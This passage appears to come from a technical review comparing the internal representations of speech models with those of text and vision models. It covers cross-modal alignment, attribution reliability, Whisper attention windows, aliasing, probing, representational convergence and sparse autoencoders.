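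The researchers matched each text token with its speech frames, averaged those frames, and compared the activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely the similarities between items in one set of activations match those in another, with a maximum of 1. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text were most alike in the middle layers, but the late layers separated the right answer from the other answers differently for the two inputs. On 233 puzzles that Qwen2.5-Omni solved only from text, the right answer's lead in probability was 0.14 larger with text, averaged over the last six layers. On 107 puzzles it solved only from speech, the lead was 0.23 larger with speech. These figures show where the divergence occurs but not why, since the puzzles were sorted by outcome.

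In Qwen2-Audio, speech and text activations were only weakly aligned to begin with. Two models that take the same kinds of input can therefore fail in different ways, so sound alone can't explain the failures.

Some of the differences probably come from sequence length. In Qwen2.5-Omni's late layers, covering 90% of the attention where the answer begins takes 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. A longer input alone could cause that. But when Hsu and colleagues edited the attention without changing the input, the separation between candidate answers changed, though not specifically in favour of the right one. Compressing the audio or merging its tokens fixed some of the errors that occurred only with speech.

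### Why frames make poor units

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these scores are stable on speech by fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 nine times with different random seeds. The models learned to identify the speaker's gender, the speaker, or the intent of a spoken command (its action, object and location). Average accuracy was at least 99% on every task, so a reliable method should highlight mostly the same parts of a recording in all nine models.

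For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, the researchers took the 20% of input parts with the highest scores and measured the overlap, averaged over $N$ recordings:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|\text{top}(A_i)_n \cap \text{top}(A_j)_n|}{|\text{top}(A_i)_n|}$$

A two-second recording has 100 frames, so each model's top set contains 20. If 12 frames are in both sets, agreement is 0.6. If the scores were random, the sets would share about four frames, for an agreement of 0.2.

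Most combinations of method, task and input had consistency scores below 0.6. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from silence to the real recording, was usually the most consistent, but it did not exceed 0.5 on most tasks. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of random deletions, barely beat chance when it deleted 10-millisecond pieces. Averaging the scores over whole words didn't help, and deleting one whole word at a time helped only on the intent tasks.

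Shen and colleagues suspect that muting one tiny, redundant piece of audio has a small and noisy effect. If a model relies on the word "kitchen", muting one of the word's 20 frames leaves 19 others with nearly the same evidence, while muting all 20 removes the word. Removing the word can therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of muting each frame alone, which would explain why averaging frame scores doesn't recover the word's effect. Gender and speaker identity don't depend on particular words, so deleting words doesn't produce stable scores for them either.

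Low agreement could also mean that the nine models rely on different cues, and the scores could be wrong even if the models agreed. The study has no text or image models, so it doesn't show that attribution is less reliable on speech. Single pixels are probably just as redundant as frames. The clearest finding is that changing only the unit the method deletes turned an unreliable result into a fairly reliable one.

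The length of a unit matters for any method that treats units in different modalities as equivalent. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) treats image patches and text tokens this way. Doing the same in speech would equate 20 milliseconds of a vowel with a word. Matching the lengths may not be enough. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) first brings the speech sequence closer to the length of the text, then adds a training objective that pulls matching speech and text together, because the two may still occupy different subspaces of the language model.

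### Does Whisper attend only to nearby sound?

Reid reports in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* that attention in Whisper tiny's encoder is highly local, whereas language models often attend to tokens because of their meaning. To test this, Reid let each position, which covers 20 milliseconds, attend only to the nearest $k$ positions on either side.

| Positions on either side | Sound on either side | Transcript |
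|---|---|---|
| 750 | 15 s | "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions", then "while feeding even hotter wings" |
| 100 | 2 s | The same up to "questions", then "what feeding, eating hot wings" and "I am Shana Evans. I'm Join Today" |
| 75 | 1.5 s | "The show with celebrities and their hot questions, what feeding, eating hot wings", then a sentence ending "I'm joined today" |
| 50 | 1 s | "The show where celebrities enter hot questions", then "what leading" twice and "what are we" |
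| 20 | 0.4 s | "I'm joined today" |
| 10 | 0.2 s | Nothing |

The wording already changes at a window size of 100, and at 75 the opening words are missing, though Reid describes the effect on performance as minimal and the transcript at 75 as reasonably precise. Some of the changes may be corrections. A version of "joined today" appears at three window sizes, so the recording probably contains it and the unrestricted model left it out.

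The test is also less strict than the window sizes suggest, because the limit applies separately in each of the encoder's four layers. With a limit of 100 positions per layer, information can move up to 400 positions in total, or eight seconds. The speech in Reid's attention plot lasts about ten seconds. Even a nearly perfect transcript at that limit would therefore not show that each position encodes only nearby sound.

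The collapse at 20 also does not show that Whisper needs distant speech. OpenAI trained the model with unrestricted attention, so any mask creates unfamiliar conditions. Whisper also pads every input to 30 seconds, and Reid found that positions in the padding attend back to the end of the speech. A narrow window blocks this for most of the padding, which could disturb the decoder even if the speech were encoded well.

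A second experiment gives better evidence of locality. Reid replaced stretches of the encoder's output with output for pure padding. Replacing the first second removed "hot ones" from the transcript and left the rest intact. Reid says that replacing half a second in the middle removed "hot questions", but the printed transcript is also missing "answer". The final layer therefore seems to store the information needed to write a word close to where the word was spoken.

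That could be due to speech itself or to the encoder's job of giving a separate decoder something to transcribe in order. A comparison with text would need to limit a text encoder's attention by number of words rather than positions. At 0.4 seconds per word, 75 positions on either side cover almost four words in each direction, so a local window for Whisper may still include most of a short sentence.

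### What strided convolutions do to frequency

The first layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are strided convolutions, which move along the sound several steps at a time. *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (Cosme-Clifford, 2026) studied how such layers affect the representation of frequency in EnCodec, DAC and Stable Audio, three models for audio compression and generation.

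One problem is aliasing. If an encoder produces $f_s$ vectors per second, a tone of frequency $f$ makes its output fluctuate at

$$\phi(f) = f \bmod f_s$$

The version of EnCodec in this study produces 150 vectors per second, so a note's components at 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 Hz end up at 100, 50, 0, 100, 50 and 0 Hz. The six components fall into three classes, which gives a collapse rate of 50%. Across 643 synthetic signals, the three models had average collapse rates of 31% to 35%, and the rates predicted from the strides alone correlated with the observed rates at about 0.99.

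Cosme-Clifford's conclusion that components in the same class become indistinguishable seems too strong. The measure is based on how fast the output fluctuates, but an encoder has many channels, and tones of 100 and 400 Hz could make different channels fluctuate at the same rate. These models also reconstruct sound with high fidelity, which would be difficult if they had lost a third of its components.

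The other problem is that the filters are broad. An encoder that processes $R$ measurements at once can't separate frequencies closer together than the sampling rate divided by $R$, because telling two similar tones apart requires a long enough stretch of sound. The narrowest filters in the three models were 10 to 35 times broader than this limit. In DAC, 825 of the 1,024 channels responded to several broad frequency ranges.

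The encoder's output still contained much of the frequency information. Cosme-Clifford passed it through a fixed bank of narrow filters and fitted a linear map back to the original activations. Trying to replace one tone in a mixture with another then had the right effect on DAC's activations in all 200 cases, compared with 60 of 200 with the five most responsive original channels. The reported gain in resolution is less convincing, because the extra filters also change the theoretical limit, and Stable Audio's narrowest filter widened from 1.47 to 2.12 Hz.

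A search for a "pitch unit" could therefore fail because of the architecture, even in a model that represents pitch well. The study didn't test wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, so we don't know whether this happens in them. At 50 frames per second, the harmonics of a 120 Hz voice would fall into only five classes, yet probes recover pitch well from the first layer of both models. Whisper separates frequencies into bands before its first convolution, so a comparison of pitch features in HuBERT and Whisper is partly a comparison of their inputs. Aliasing also occurs in image models, as the two versions of AlexNet in the metamer study showed.

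### A language model without a speech encoder

Google's Gemma-4-12B has no convolutional speech encoder, so if such encoders were responsible for the progression from pitch to phones, the progression should disappear in this model. The model cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces, and one linear map turns each piece into a vector the same size as a text token's. The same 48 layers that process text then process these vectors.

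In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of the model using 4,620 English recordings.

| Property | Best layer | Best score | Score at layer 24 | Score at layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (variance explained) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Speaker, among known speakers (accuracy) | 6 | 99.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
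| Phone, 57 classes (F1) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

A linear probe for pitch explained none of the variance at layer 0, before any of the network's 48 layers. This makes sense because turning a waveform upside down leaves its pitch unchanged but reverses the sign of every measurement's contribution to a linear score. The network has to compute pitch nonlinearly, and does so within four layers.

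The order from pitch to phones therefore doesn't depend on a convolutional encoder. The depth at which phones peak does seem to depend on the model. They peak less than a quarter of the way through Gemma-4-12B, about halfway through wav2vec 2.0 and later still in HuBERT, although all three process speech. Gemma may handle phones early because it also has to produce language after processing the sound. In Gemma, as in many speech encoders, gender stays readable deeper into the network than speaker identity does, and its score stays within 5% of its peak up to layer 33.

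Rahul and colleagues trained control probes on shuffled labels at every layer, and these scored far below the real probes at the layers where the real probes peaked. But this control doesn't measure how much probes could read from an untrained decoder. The study also didn't compare speech and text inputs, which would be unusually easy with this model. Researchers could give it the transcripts as text and probe the same layers for parts of speech and meaning in both inputs. That would hold the weights fixed and avoid the speech encoder that complicates the results from Qwen2.5-Omni.

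### Do models of different modalities converge?

Among speech models, the training objective often matters more than the architecture. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, cites a 2021 study by Chung and colleagues that found this when comparing how similar the models' representations are. The layer curves fit this finding, since re-clustering HuBERT's training labels moved the peak for phones. Training data matter too, though a HuBERT trained on non-speech sounds did surprisingly well on English consonants.

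In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they grow and learn more tasks, whatever their objective or modality. If so, differences between speech and text models would mostly mean that the models are still too small or too specialised.

Their main test uses captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, it finds the $k$ pictures that a vision model places closest to the picture and the $k$ captions that a language model places closest to the caption:

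$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^{\text{image}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

If three of the ten pictures nearest to a beach photograph have captions among the ten nearest to the photograph's own caption, the overlap for that pair is 0.3. Language models that predict text better had more overlap with vision models. For sound, Huh and colleagues only cite work that found that auditory models roughly align with language models up to a linear transformation.

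*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has since narrowed the claim considerably. It showed that many similarity scores rise with model size even when two sets of activations are unrelated. Wider layers raise measures such as CKA. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score will be higher by chance alone. When the researchers corrected for both effects by shuffling which activations were matched, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained.

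Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this overlap is coarse. At $k = 10$, it was 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to choose from, but 0.008 with 15 million. Two models of the same modality still had an overlap of 0.35 or more in the corresponding tests. A small collection may contain only a few pictures of cars, so both models pick them. In a large collection, the vision model can pick cars in the same pose, while the language model can pick captions about the same make. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, also note that overlap between neighbours is a weak form of agreement, and that convergence on one representation would be the strongest.

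Similarity can also come from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that their CKA was higher before training (0.864) than after (0.612). Any comparison of speech and text transformers therefore needs untrained versions of both.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers newer evidence for convergence between language and vision that doesn't rely on neighbours. It compares how activations affect a model's output, and finds that a single rotation roughly maps one model's vectors onto another's. A word's vector from a text-only model, once rotated, changed which object a vision-language model reported in a picture. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it predicts what an intervention will do. Nobody seems to have tried this method on a speech model.

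Alignment with audio has been tested much less. Koepke and colleagues paired an audio encoder with a language model on 100,000 captioned sounds and found the same drop in alignment as the collection grew. Stronger language models were no better aligned with the audio encoder, but the short captions limit how much agreement is possible. The score also depends on the prompt. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) raised a language model's alignment with an audio encoder by asking it to imagine hearing each caption before it continued the text.

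These tests pair sounds with descriptions, whereas the natural text to pair with speech is a transcript. One transcript can match recordings from a thousand speakers. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap falls when one caption has several pictures, even when any of them counts as a match. A low score between HuBERT and a text model could therefore come from the pairing, and averaging over speakers before comparing the models would be a fairer test.

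*Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the training objective. In augmentation-based training, a model is given two altered versions of one input, such as two crops of a photograph, and learns to give them similar vectors that differ from those of other inputs. The researchers prove that if two models of different modalities both do this well enough, their representations must align. If either model does it badly enough, the representations can't align fully. The idea is that the alterations remove details specific to one modality and leave the content that both share.

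Their experiments support this. The same vision transformer aligned substantially better with text models after augmentation-based training than after supervised training. Augmentation-based training was also associated with higher alignment across 53 existing text, vision and audio encoders. This is some of the best evidence that training objectives can create similarities between modalities, but the audio tests again used captioned sounds.

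For speech, the prediction depends on the choice of alterations. Training a model to match two voices saying the same word would favour information about the words spoken, while training it to match two excerpts from one recording would favour information about the speaker and the room. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are trained in neither way, so it isn't clear what Mashiah and colleagues' proof implies for them.

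### Dictionaries shared between modalities

If speech and text models used the same concepts, a single SAE trained on both should find features that respond to a word in both writing and speech. Results from images and text show that failing to find such features is weak evidence against shared concepts. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) explains why an SAE tends to split a concept into one feature per modality.

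Suppose the directions for "dog" in images and in text are 60 degrees apart. One shared dictionary vector halfway between them would be 30 degrees from each and leave $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of the squared length unexplained, while two separate vectors would leave none. Training for accurate reconstruction therefore favours separate features when the dictionary is large enough. If it is too small, the SAE may instead merge directions that have different meanings.

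The type of SAE also affects whether features appear to be shared across modalities. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trained several types on models that already place images and text in a common space. Standard SAEs mostly learned separate features for each modality. A version based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to explain what the previous ones missed, found many more features that responded to both. Since the models were the same, the separation between modalities came at least partly from the analysis method.

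For speech, the closest experiment is *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, which trained SAEs on CosyVoice3, a model that reads text and then generates speech tokens in the same layers. A feature counted as "mixed" if between 20% and 80% of its 20 strongest activations fell on speech. At layer 12, 47% of features were mixed. At layer 20, only 4% were mixed and 74% responded mainly to speech. In the final layer, 83% responded mainly to text.

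Such large changes within one model suggest that the share of features common to speech and text depends on the stage of processing and isn't a fixed property of the two modalities. Mixed features don't necessarily represent shared concepts, though some clearly did, such as one for the word "middle" in writing and in speech. When an AI model used the features' labels to recognise new examples, it scored 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for speech features and 0.56 for mixed ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The low score for speech could reflect how well that AI model processes audio as much as the features themselves, since the same model wrote and tested the labels and no people checked them.

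CosyVoice3 isn't a perfectly matched comparison either, because it takes text as instructions and produces speech as output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that two features can share a label but differ in direction or causal role, so conclusions about the geometry of text features don't necessarily apply to speech features.

### Which cause explains which difference?

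Few of the differences between speech models and other models have a single established cause. The table gives the most likely cause of each difference, or "unknown" where several explanations fit about equally well.

| Observed difference | Likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can optimize sounds and images directly, but not text | Signal | Sound and pixels can change by tiny amounts, tokens can't |
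| Speech models have features for the start and end of speech | Signal | Text usually has no silence to mark |
| Frame scores vary between runs, while word scores are stable on word-based tasks | Analysis method | The models are the same and only the unit changes |
| Erasing a vowel takes far more sparse features than erasing a concept from a text model | Analysis method, at least partly | The usual tests on text are more lenient |
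| Single channels in audio codecs respond to many frequencies | Architecture | Kernel sizes and strides predict how broad the best filters are |
| Phones stay readable up to HuBERT's last layers but not wav2vec 2.0's | Objective | The difference appears after HuBERT's labels are re-clustered |
| Phones peak much earlier in Gemma-4-12B than in speech encoders | Architecture or objective | All of these models process speech |
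| HuBERT and Whisper share very few sparse features | Unknown | Their inputs, objectives and training data all differ |
| Syntax and meaning peak together in 12-layer speech models but apart in BERT | Unknown | The input units, labels and objectives differ |
| The same model answers spoken questions less accurately than written ones | Unknown | Sequence length explains some errors, and the form of the gap varies between models |
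| Speech features are harder to label than text features | Unknown | The labelling model may understand audio less well |
| Stronger language models align better with vision models but not with an audio encoder | Unknown | The audio captions were short and the test covered one encoder |
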